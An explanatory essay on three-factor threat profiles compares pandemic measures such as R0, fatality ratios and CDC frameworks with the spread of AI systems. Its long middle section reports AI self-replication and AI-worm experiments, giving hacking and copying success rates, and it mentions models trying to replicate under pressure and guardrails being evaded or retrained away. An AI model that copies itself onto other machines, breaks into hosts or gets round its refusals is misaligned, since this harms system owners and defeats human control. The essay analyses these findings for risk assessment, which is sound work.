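# Three-factor threat profiles for dangerous technologies, and their limits

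## What a three-factor threat profile is

A three-factor threat profile describes a hazard by rating three traits, most often how far it spreads, how much harm it does and how hard it is to notice. Epidemiologists, engineers, chemical regulators and security analysts all use roughly this kind of profile, and people who assess AI systems have begun to use them too. The fields do not agree on which three traits to rate, and no single standard has this name.

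In July 2026 the US news site Axios published such a profile without calling it one. Its *Behind the Curtain* columnists privately ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most, and almost all name a killer pathogen "spreading too silently, widely and quickly to stop". Axios attached no names or numbers to these answers, so it is hard to know how many leaders share the fear. A month earlier, though, the AI chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted Congress to mandate screening of synthetic DNA sales. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they reasoned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept such weapons out of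 reach.

The phrase in Axios combines several traits. "Killer" rates severity, meaning how much harm the hazard does. "Widely and quickly" rates spread, and "silently" rates detectability, meaning how early and reliably people notice the hazard. The last two words, "to stop", differ because whether anyone can stop an outbreak depends on tests, hospitals and vaccines as well as on the pathogen. One country might contain an outbreak that another could not. The phrase also gives no probability, and Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely.

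### Hazard, risk, capability and propensity

A hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Risk combines the possible harms from a hazard with how likely each one is. A dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard however secure the locks are, but better locks lower the risk.

Sources define "hazard" and "threat" differently. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Safety engineers tend to distinguish the source of harm from the event. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an advanced AI system is safe, the hazard is the source of harm (the virus in the freezer) and the "hazardous event" is the event that can cause harm (the leak). The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon, reproduced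 on FEMA's *Definitions* page, defines a "threat" as any occurrence, person or action with the potential to do harm, which includes both floods and terrorists.

A threat profile is a short description of a hazard by a fixed set of rated traits. The set is fixed so that analysts can compare one hazard with another. The hazard need not involve an attacker, but security specialists also use the phrase more narrowly, for descriptions of attackers. *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides from Sandia, a US national laboratory, uses "threat profile" as the heading for a table that describes attackers by their commitment (intensity, stealth and time) and resources (technical staff, knowledge and access). A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff and can spend years or decades on an attack.

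AI assessment needs two more terms, because an AI system may be able to do something and still not do it. Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to, and propensity is what it tends to do without such direction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains.

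More capability makes success at a task more likely, or at least no less likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model can have so little caution that it helps a poisoner, or so much that it refuses to explain a medicine label. Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, modeled this mathematically: the chance of success is high while a propensity stays inside an "ideal band" and drops on either side of it. Propensity therefore fits awkwardly into a profile in which a higher score always means a worse hazard.

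Capability tests help an assessor describe the hazard, but propensity matters more when the assessor also considers likelihood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports testing propensities because they bear on how likely a capability is to cause harm. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI developers similarly obliges them to consider propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model's tools and access allow it to do) as well as capabilities.

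Measuring a propensity is harder than defining one. The usual method is to describe a situation to a model in a few lines and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers carry over to AI agents, which act through software tools. An agent has to work out from a mass of emails and files that it is in such a situation. They concede that whether the answers carry over is still an empirical question.

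Propensities are also easier to change than capabilities. Refusing a dangerous request is a propensity, and the *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, a user doesn't even need such a workaround. As Axios pointed out, someone outside any regulatory regime can retrain the model to evade its guardrails. It therefore seems safer to base an open-weight model's profile on capability and give little credit for good behaviour.

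### Likelihood times consequence, and the security triad

People often confuse a profile of traits with two older schemes. The more common one multiplies the likelihood of an event by its consequences. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a National Academies book, contains the version for bioterrorism. Each agent *i* gets a probability of use, pᵢ, and an expected consequence, E(Cᵢ). Total risk is the sum over all agents:

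R = Σ pᵢ × E(Cᵢ)

The relative risk of one agent is its product divided by R. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of use and an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, while another has a 10% chance and an expected toll of 500. The first contributes 100 expected deaths and the second 50, so the first accounts for two thirds of their combined risk.

Spread, severity and detectability all affect this sum, but only through the single figure for consequences. For example, in a survey that Axios cited in the same column, 272 researchers put a 12% chance on AI's dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A silent epidemic and a conspicuous cyberattack could both pass that threshold, but they would call for quite different preparations. The sum also needs a value for pᵢ,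 which is mostly expert judgement for a weapon nobody has used or an AI system nobody has built.

Security analysts have a second scheme, which combines capability, intent and opportunity. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced its core to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament, in which perceived threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent. Because the terms are multiplied, removing either one reduces the threat to zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. According to Greenhough, the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, although the weapons remained. Analysts often add opportunity as a third factor, meaning access to the target at a usable moment.

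The formula works for adversaries but not for other threats. A natural virus has no intent, so it scores zero however many people it could kill. The term "capability" can also cause confusion, because in the triad it describes a hostile person or state, while in AI assessment it describes the model.

### Which three factors

Three established schemes show how far the choice of factors varies. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis, which has roots in US military procedures of 1949, to go through the ways a part can fail. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched an assessment of influenza epidemics in 2017, and *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) sets out its three original indicators. *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2013)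 presents the third scheme, a test for chemicals that could disrupt the planet as a whole.

| Scheme | Object of the assessment | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A way in which a part or process can fail | Severity: how bad the effect is | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Detection: how likely the failure is to escape notice before it reaches the user |
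| WHO's original influenza assessment | An epidemic already under way | Transmissibility: how many people fall sick each week | Seriousness: how sick an infected person gets | Impact: the effect on health care and society |
| Chemical test | A substance or mixture | Disruptive effect: unknown harm to a vital Earth system process | Late discovery: nobody finds the effect until it is global | Irreversibility: nobody can readily undo it |

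In the first row, the third factor is the chance of missing a fault; in the second, it is the load on hospitals; and in the third, it is the permanence of the damage. The other columns do not match well either. The chemical test includes something like detectability, but as its second factor. Engineering has no factor for spread, and its occurrence score is a kind of likelihood, so the distinction between a profile of traits and a likelihood-based scheme is unclear even in the field that has used such scores the longest.

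There is no standard set of factors, and individual schemes change over time. WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA*, the agency's page on its influenza assessment, now lists four indicators, the added one being morbidity and mortality. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses two, transmissibility and severity, in its *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)*. Neither agency rates detectability, understandably, since both assessments start after a virus has been noticed and is spreading from person to person. The omission would be much more serious for a hazard that has yet to appear.

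### What profiles are for

A profile is most useful when there is no record of harm to consult. Insurers can price fire insurance using data on past fires, but nobody can do that for a new pathogen, chemical or AI system. Analysts may still be able to measure some of its traits long before they can measure the damage it does.

Official recognition that the industrial chemical PFOA causes cancer in humans came in 2024, 75 years after it went on the market (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins 2026, *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*). PFOA belongs to a family of compounds with very stable carbon–fluorine bonds. In 1972, without any record of poisoned people to cite, a researcher named Goldman warned that this stability, together with the growing use of such compounds, made them at least a potential threat to the environment.

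The other use is deciding where to look first. *Categorizing threat*, by Duggan, Gaines and Veitch, starts from the problem that defenders of government systems face too many adversaries to list each one's capabilities, and that much of the detail about the most serious ones is secret. A generic profile lets defenders plan against a type of attacker instead.

Chemists have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) turned the three conditions of the chemical test into profiles for screening programmes. Reppas-Chrysovitsinos, Sobek and MacLeod (2017) then screened 8,648 chemicals by computer in *In Silico Screening-Level Prioritization of 8468 Chemicals Produced in OECD Countries* (the title transposes two digits). They used two profiles of this type and two from existing regulation, all based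 on traits such as how long a substance lasts and how far it travels. They ranked each chemical against 148 well-studied substances, and 577 of the 8,648, about one in fifteen, scored above 90 out of 100 on at least one profile.

A high score in that screen is only a reason to study a chemical. Reppas-Chrysovitsinos and colleagues state that their scores have no regulatory or risk significance. An earlier screen of the same database provides some evidence that the approach can find real pollutants. It flagged a few chemicals that were not known to be pollutants, and researchers later detected them in air and sediment near Stockholm. But the screen covers only traits that a computer can estimate from a molecule's structure. MacLeod and colleagues regard the remaining condition, a harmful effect that nobody yet knows about, as the hardest to screen for.

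### Three invented hazards

Three made-up cases make the trade-offs between factors easier to follow.

- **Hazard A** is a contagious disease that kills many of the people who catch it. It shows itself quickly: patients fall visibly ill soon after infection, and doctors recognise what they are seeing.
- **Hazard B** is a disease that spreads just as readily as A and kills a smaller share of those who catch it. It is often silent, so many of the people who pass it on feel perfectly well.
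- **Hazard C** is a release of poison in one place. It reaches 1,000 people, kills half of them and does not spread.

C has a very high severity per case, since few infectious diseases kill half the people they reach, but its total severity stays at 500 deaths because it reaches only 1,000 people. Late detection would matter less for C than for A or B, because a delay adds nobody to the 1,000. Each day's delay lets A and B reach more people, up to the number they can infect.

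Ranking A against B is harder. A kills more of its patients, but health workers can find and isolate them. B's carriers can feel well enough to go to work, so they spread it before they are found. Which disease kills more people in total depends on how much B spreads in that time and how much lower its death rate is, and ratings of "high" and "low" do not give either amount.

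## How spread is measured in pathogens and in AI systems

Epidemiologists describe spread with two numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections one case causes when everyone is susceptible and nobody does anything to stop the disease. The generation time is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

Suppose hazards A and B, the two invented diseases, both have an R0 of 3 and a generation time of 6 days. One case leads to 3 more, those lead to 9, and those to 27. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Hazard C, the poison release, has an R0 of 0 because its victims pass nothing on.

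### From R0 to doubling time

Early in an outbreak, almost everyone a patient meets is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows by a roughly constant proportion each day. In the simplest models, the daily growth rate *r* depends on R0 and the generation time *T*:

r = (R0 − 1) / T

The formula subtracts 1 because each patient eventually recovers or dies, so a case that causes 3 others adds only 2 to the total. Anything that grows at a constant rate *r* doubles in ln(2)/r days, where ln(2) is about 0.693. This gives an approximate doubling time:

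doubling time ≈ ln(2) × T / (R0 − 1)

For A and B, with an R0 of 3, the doubling time is 0.693 × 6 / 2, or about 2.1 days. If R0 were 1.5 instead, it would be 0.693 × 6 / 0.5, or about 8.3 days, which is four times as long. After 30 days, one infection would grow to about 22,000 at an R0 of 3 and about 12 at an R0 of 1.5.

The formula assumes that generation times vary widely, with some patients infecting people almost at once and others much later. If every patient infected others exactly 6 days after catching the disease, cases would triple every 6 days and the doubling time would be 3.8 days. The approximation is good enough to compare two hazards, but a forecaster would need to know how generation times vary.

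How fast a disease spreads depends on its generation time as well as its R0. A disease with an R0 of 1.5 and a generation time of 1.5 days also doubles in about 2.1 days, as fast as A and B, but it would infect a smaller share of the population. In the same simple model, with no countermeasures, an outbreak with an R0 of 3 eventually infects about 94% of the population and one with an R0 of 1.5 about 58%, whatever the generation time. A single score for spread has to combine speed and reach, and two assessors could reasonably weight them differently.

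### Why R0 depends on the population

The same virus can have a different R0 in different places. In a simple model, R0 is the product of three quantities: how many people a patient meets per day, the chance of infecting each of them, and how many days the patient stays infectious. If patients in a city meet 10 people a day, infect 5% of them and stay infectious for 6 days, R0 is 10 × 0.05 × 6 = 3. In a district where people meet only 5 others a day, the same virus has an R0 of 1.5.

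Customs, crowding, the weather and how ill patients feel can all change these quantities. Immunity also affects spread, but R0 is defined for a population with no immunity. If half the city were already immune, each case would cause 1.5 others on average, which epidemiologists call the effective reproduction number. A rating for spread is therefore meaningful only for a stated population.

### Computer worms

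A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Its spread depends on similar quantities: how many machines it tries to infect per day, how many of those attempts succeed, and how long it runs before somebody removes it. But the time scale can be very different.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is one of the best-measured cases. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, roughly 21,000 times as fast as hazards A and B. Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It spread this fast partly because it was only 376 bytes long.

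A worm's spread also depends on how many machines are susceptible to it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. A patch for the flaw it used had been available for months, so the susceptible population was the machines whose owners had not installed it. Guan and colleagues note that patching a fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt such worms.

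### Three meanings of spread for an AI system

"Spread" can mean three different things when the hazard is an AI system, and only one of them works like an infection.

An AI system might copy itself onto other machines. To do this, it would mainly have to move the file that holds its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Hintze (2026) observed in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying this file takes few resources and is exact. Each copy could make more, so a reproduction number and a generation time both apply. Because the copying is exact, no variation builds up between copies, so a system that spreads this way does not evolve as a virus does.

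People can also copy an open-weight model. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai chose two such models for a 2024 test partly because millions of developers used them. One download site can supply everybody, so the number of copies depends on how many people want the model rather than on how many more each copy makes. The natural measure is the number of downloads or, better, of copies in use, though the developer may have no way to count or recall those copies.

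In other cases, one model is used in many places, often through its developer's servers. The weights may never leave the company, but more and more people and businesses depend on them. A fault in the model could reach all of its users at once, which looks more like hazard C than hazard A. R0 would be meaningless here, and a useful measure would be the number of users together with what the model can do on their behalf.

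Nearly all the experiments concern systems that copy themselves.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The Fudan test is now mainly of historical interest. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, to software that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to start a separate working copy of itself on the same device. The Llama system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10. In one failed trial, a system shut down the server that was running its model.

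Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. The task was much easier than spreading in the wild, since neither system had to break into anything or pay for computing power. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, noted that it fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The critique still accepted that even fairly weak models could copy themselves.

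In a larger follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan group (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gave 32 systems ten trials each and found that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smallest successful models could run on a personal computer. But the group defined self-replication as copying to a device that the system could already access, so these rates also don't reflect most of what would limit spread in practice.

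The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, which splits replication into four skills: obtaining the model's weights, getting resources such as money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The best model tested scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, or on 9 of 20 counting only the hardest variants.

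Those scores are easy to misread because they count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model that completes a task only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of passing. Every model also failed the test's identity check, so they would all have had difficulty opening a bank account. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

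*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, compared the 2025 Fudan study with RepliBench and found that their results conflicted. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the Fudan group showed that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench found them weak at several tasks they would need to do before and after copying. The review noted that neither study showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles.

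### Copying that starts with a break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI systems to break into a designated server and set up a working copy of a model there. No human helped once a run had started. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

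Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights are not public, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. The Qwen systems in the test copied their own weights. The main results exclude runs in which a system refused the task, but the last column of the table counts refusals as failures.

| System | What it copied | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
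|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year, and newer models have come out since. OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over a similar period. Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

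The table also shows that the improvement came from moving a very large model and starting it up, which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but failed to finish the copy in 34. The targets were too easy for the test to show whether hacking ability had also improved.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one machine and copied itself through three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. Each generation took about 54 minutes on average, compared with 6 days for hazards A and B.

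A single chain does not show how often chains succeed. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each on a different target and again without refusals. With one try per stage, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three.

All these figures measure capability, since the researchers told the systems to replicate. The evidence on propensity is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of machines. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Propensity would matter less if a person released the system on purpose, as writers of ordinary malware do. That person would still have to get past any refusals, but Air and colleagues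 found these inconsistent and fairly easy to avoid.

### The objection that the targets were too easy

Security experts mostly accepted that the copying was real but doubted that it would work outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the systems had performed fairly standard intrusion tasks.

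Air and colleagues had answered much of this in the paper. They acknowledged that each target had one deliberate, easily exploited weakness and none of the defences that real systems usually have. They argued that these types of weakness turn up regularly in real software, and that AI hacking ability is advancing anyway. They also regarded the copying that follows a break-in as their main contribution.

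That reply seems fair as a defence of the experiment. Nobody had shown the copying stage combined with a break-in before, and weakly defended targets don't make a 119-gigabyte model any easier to install. But the reply doesn't justify using the success rates as estimates of spread, because a system must break into a machine before it can copy itself there.

The size of the files also raises doubt about whether a model could spread unnoticed. O'Reilly thought sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new machine would be extremely conspicuous, and Hintze likewise expects covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect. Air and colleagues replied that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. They put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes and cited a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, went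 further and told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments do not establish that, because nobody tried to shut the models down.

### Spread through a network

Two later studies looked at something closer to an outbreak. In a project led from the University of Toronto, Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a different approach for each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common security weaknesses. On average, it spread to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and went through about five generations of copying.

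Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every 38 hours. The early pace was probably faster, because a worm in a closed network runs out of targets. Still, 38 hours is much closer to the 50 hours of hazards A and B than to Slammer's 8.5 seconds. Unlike Slammer, which did the same thing every time, an AI worm has to work out what to do on each machine.

Infected machines without a suitable GPU held no copy of the model and instead sent their queries to infected machines with suitable GPUs. This makes "number of copies" ambiguous, but it also lets the worm spread to devices that could never run the model themselves.

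In October, Anthropic looked at whether AI models could self-replicate on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from doing so, with a doubling time of days. In their network test, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread to all 8 simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials. However, it ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it. It installed a much smaller model on them, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

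Critics were blunter about these experiments than about Palisade's. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said they showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that gaining access was trivial and the result was "not full propagation", though he expects self-replicating models eventually. Zhou and Freeman called their result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices accepted connections without a login.

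At the pace Anthropic measured on cheap TV boxes, a small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would therefore take around 6,300 years of work in total, but the growing number of copies would share that work. If every infected host could set up one more every 28 hours, 21 doublings would produce two million in under 25 days. Nobody has shown that hosts could do this, and the 25-day estimate leaves out failures, removals and a shrinking supply of targets.

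### Why a success rate is not a reproduction number

A success rate of 33% means that a third of attempts worked on the targets the researchers supplied. To get from there to a reproduction number, an assessor has to know what happens to a copy outside the laboratory. A rough formula, similar to the one for R0, is:

R = a × d × v × c × s

Here *a* is the number of machines each copy tries per day, and *d* is the number of days before someone removes the copy. Of the machines tried, *v* is the share with a weakness the system can use, and *c* is the share of those vulnerable machines powerful enough to run the model. The success rate from the test is *s*. In the invented cases below, each copy tries 20 machines a day.

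| Invented case | Days before removal (*d*) | Vulnerable (*v*) | Powerful enough (*c*) | Success rate (*s*) | New copies per copy (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine resembles the test targets | 10 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 66 |
| Poorly defended network | 10 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Same network, quick removal | 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 0.13 |
| Well-defended network | 10 | 1% | 5% | 33% | 0.03 |
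| Well-defended network, better model | 10 | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0.08 |

The same success rate of 33% can produce anything from an explosive outbreak to one that dies out almost immediately. Raising it to 81%, the best rate in the Palisade test, multiplies R by about 2.5, far too little to start an outbreak in the well-defended network. In the poorly defended one, R is only just above 1, so if owners patched a quarter of the vulnerable machines, R would fall below 1 and the outbreak would shrink.

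The time per copy can mislead in the same way. In the poorly defended network, each copy produces a new one only about every 7.6 days, because most of the machines it tries are unsuitable. The 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade test covered only the takeover of a suitable machine that the researchers had already chosen.

How often a system can retry also matters. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that individual attempts by the Toronto worm succeeded only 44% of the time, but that the worm made several in parallel. Three independent attempts at the same machine would raise the chance of at least one success from 44% to 82%. The worm's use of borrowed computing power also raises *c*, because machines that can't run the model can still be victims.

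Measures of spread also need correcting for what counts as a copy. In a study of very small models that train their own successors, Hintze counted only offspring that could reproduce. Most of Palisade's success rates include any copy that answered queries, even if it could do nothing else. When Air and colleagues required the system to launch the next round itself, 2 of 32 runs succeeded for Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 for another Qwen model, about 6% in each case.

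The values of *v* and *c* are hardest to find for the real internet. Air and colleagues say only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, although that share is growing and capable models are getting smaller. They think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding servers that are both powerful enough and open to attack, but they did not test this.

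## How severity is measured

Severity can mean the harm to each victim or the total harm, and the two are very different for hazard C, the poison release. Comparing C with the two invented diseases requires specific death rates, so suppose that A kills 10% of the people it infects and B kills 1%.

Percentages like these depend on who counts as a case. The infection fatality ratio is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die. The case fatality ratio is the share of diagnosed cases who die. If B infects 10,000 people and kills 100 of them, its infection fatality ratio is 1%. If doctors diagnose only 2,000 of the 10,000, including everyone who dies, its case fatality ratio is 5%.

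Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *The severity of pandemic H1N1 influenza in the United States*, a study of the 2009 pandemic, defines the case fatality ratio as the chance that an infection causes death, which is the definition of the infection fatality ratio. No validated blood test for past infection was widely available, so the study estimated deaths per symptomatic case instead. That ratio usually falls between the other two.

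### Why early estimates mislead

In April 2009, health authorities noticed a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. Mexico tested mainly severe cases and had reported 1,204 confirmed infections by 8 May. *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers* used the infection rate among visitors to estimate that Mexico had at least 113,000 to 375,000 cases in April alone. The US count was also far too low. US laboratories confirmed 43,677 cases by the end of July, but *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) put the true number between 1.8 and 5.7 million.

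Missing so many mild cases makes a disease look much deadlier than it is, as two Greek studies of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic show. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* divided deaths by laboratory-confirmed cases and got 0.82%. *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)* divided them by the estimated number of people with symptoms and got 0.0175%, about 1/47 of the first figure.

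Argentina looked unusually hard hit for a similar reason. Early in the pandemic, it attributed more deaths to the virus than any country except the United States, which had more than seven times as many people. According to *Mortality, Severe Acute Respiratory Infection, and Influenza-Like Illness Associated with Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09*, later data suggested that infected Argentines may have died at about the same rate as people elsewhere, and that the country had sampled its severe patients first.

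The early figures also affected policy. By 1 May, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had reports of 141 American cases, one death, and deaths among healthy young adults in Mexico. It recommended that communities with confirmed cases consider closing their schools. Four days later, with 403 cases reported and few people in hospital, the CDC advised that schools did not need to close. Some health departments had trouble explaining the change, as Qualls, Levitt and colleagues (2017) recount in *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*.

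An early estimate can also be too low, because deaths lag behind cases. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, developed a correction for this delay. In the Greek data, the average time from first symptoms to death was 16 days. If cases double every 8 days, there are four times as many cases today as there were 16 days ago, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives only about a quarter of the true ratio. The correction uses only confirmed cases, so it doesn't account for missed mild cases, which were the larger problem in 2009.

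### From harm per case to total harm

The total number of deaths is the number of people infected multiplied by the infection fatality ratio. For an outbreak that nobody tries to stop, the final-size equation gives the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

The last term is the share of people who escape infection. Over the whole outbreak, an average person has R0 × z contacts that could infect them. If those contacts fall at random, the chance of having none is exp(−R0 × z).

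Because *z* is on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for *z* and keep putting the result back in. With an R0 of 3, a guess of 0.90 gives 0.933, and 0.933 gives 0.939. After a few more rounds the answer settles at 0.94, which is the 94% given earlier.

In a town of one million people, with no immunity and no response, the three hazards would have these results:

| Hazard | People reached | Share of them who die | Deaths |
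|---|---|---|---|
| A | 940,000 | 10% | 94,000 |
| B | 940,000 | 1% | 9,400 |
| C | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Someone who catches B is one-fiftieth as likely to die as someone C reaches, but B kills about 19 times as many people as C. A response would lower the death tolls of A and B by different proportions.

Deaths are proportional to the fatality ratio but not to R0. Doubling R0 from 3 to 6 raises the share infected only from 94% to 99.7%, because an R0 of 3 already infects almost everyone. Small changes in R0 matter much more near the threshold of 1, where an increase from 1.1 to 1.5 raises the share infected from about 18% to 58%. The equation assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, so a real outbreak would usually infect fewer people.

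The 1918 influenza pandemic was catastrophic even though its reported fatality rate was much lower than hazard A's. Most accounts give a case fatality ratio of about 2.5%. Qualls and colleagues report that about a quarter of the United States population fell ill and some 500,000 people died. WHO puts the worldwide death toll at 50 to 100 million.

These figures are inconsistent. At a case fatality rate of 2.5%, even 50 million deaths would require 2 billion cases, and fewer than 2 billion people were alive in 1918. Either the estimate of worldwide deaths is too high or, more probably, the disease killed a much larger share of its victims in poor countries than in the countries that kept good records.

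### The US framework

In 2007, the CDC introduced a Pandemic Severity Index that rated pandemics by fatality alone. It had five categories, much like the hurricane scale, according to *CDC Rates Flu Pandemics on Killing Power, with Category Five the Worst* in Patient Care Online. The index assumed that 30% of Americans would fall ill in any pandemic. It was of little use in the 2009 pandemic because nobody could measure fatality well in the first weeks.

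CDC replaced it with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which plots transmissibility against clinical severity, meaning how ill infected people become. Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) set out the two-stage method in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*.

In roughly the first three to four weeks of a pandemic, officials only sort each measure into a lower or a higher half. Transmissibility counts as high if R0 is at least 1.8 or if more than 20% of a patient's household is infected. Clinical severity counts as high if the upper estimate of the case fatality ratio is at least 1% or if at least 10% of cases may need hospital care. The two results put the pandemic in one of four quadrants. Early fatality figures in 2009 were about ten times too high, so Reed and colleagues set this early fatality cut-off at ten times the midpoint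 of the later scale.

Better data may take four to eight weeks or longer to arrive. Officials then score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and clinical severity from 1 to 7, and plot the pandemic on a chart. If several measures are available, they use the median score. The 2009 pandemic had an R0 of 1.4 and infected 13% of household contacts, so it scores 3 for transmissibility. About 0.02% of people with symptoms died, so it scores 2 for clinical severity. The 1918 pandemic is in the top right corner of the chart.

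A single point on the chart can hide large differences between groups. In 2009, under-18s scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for clinical severity, because many fell ill and very few died. People over 65 scored 2 and 4.

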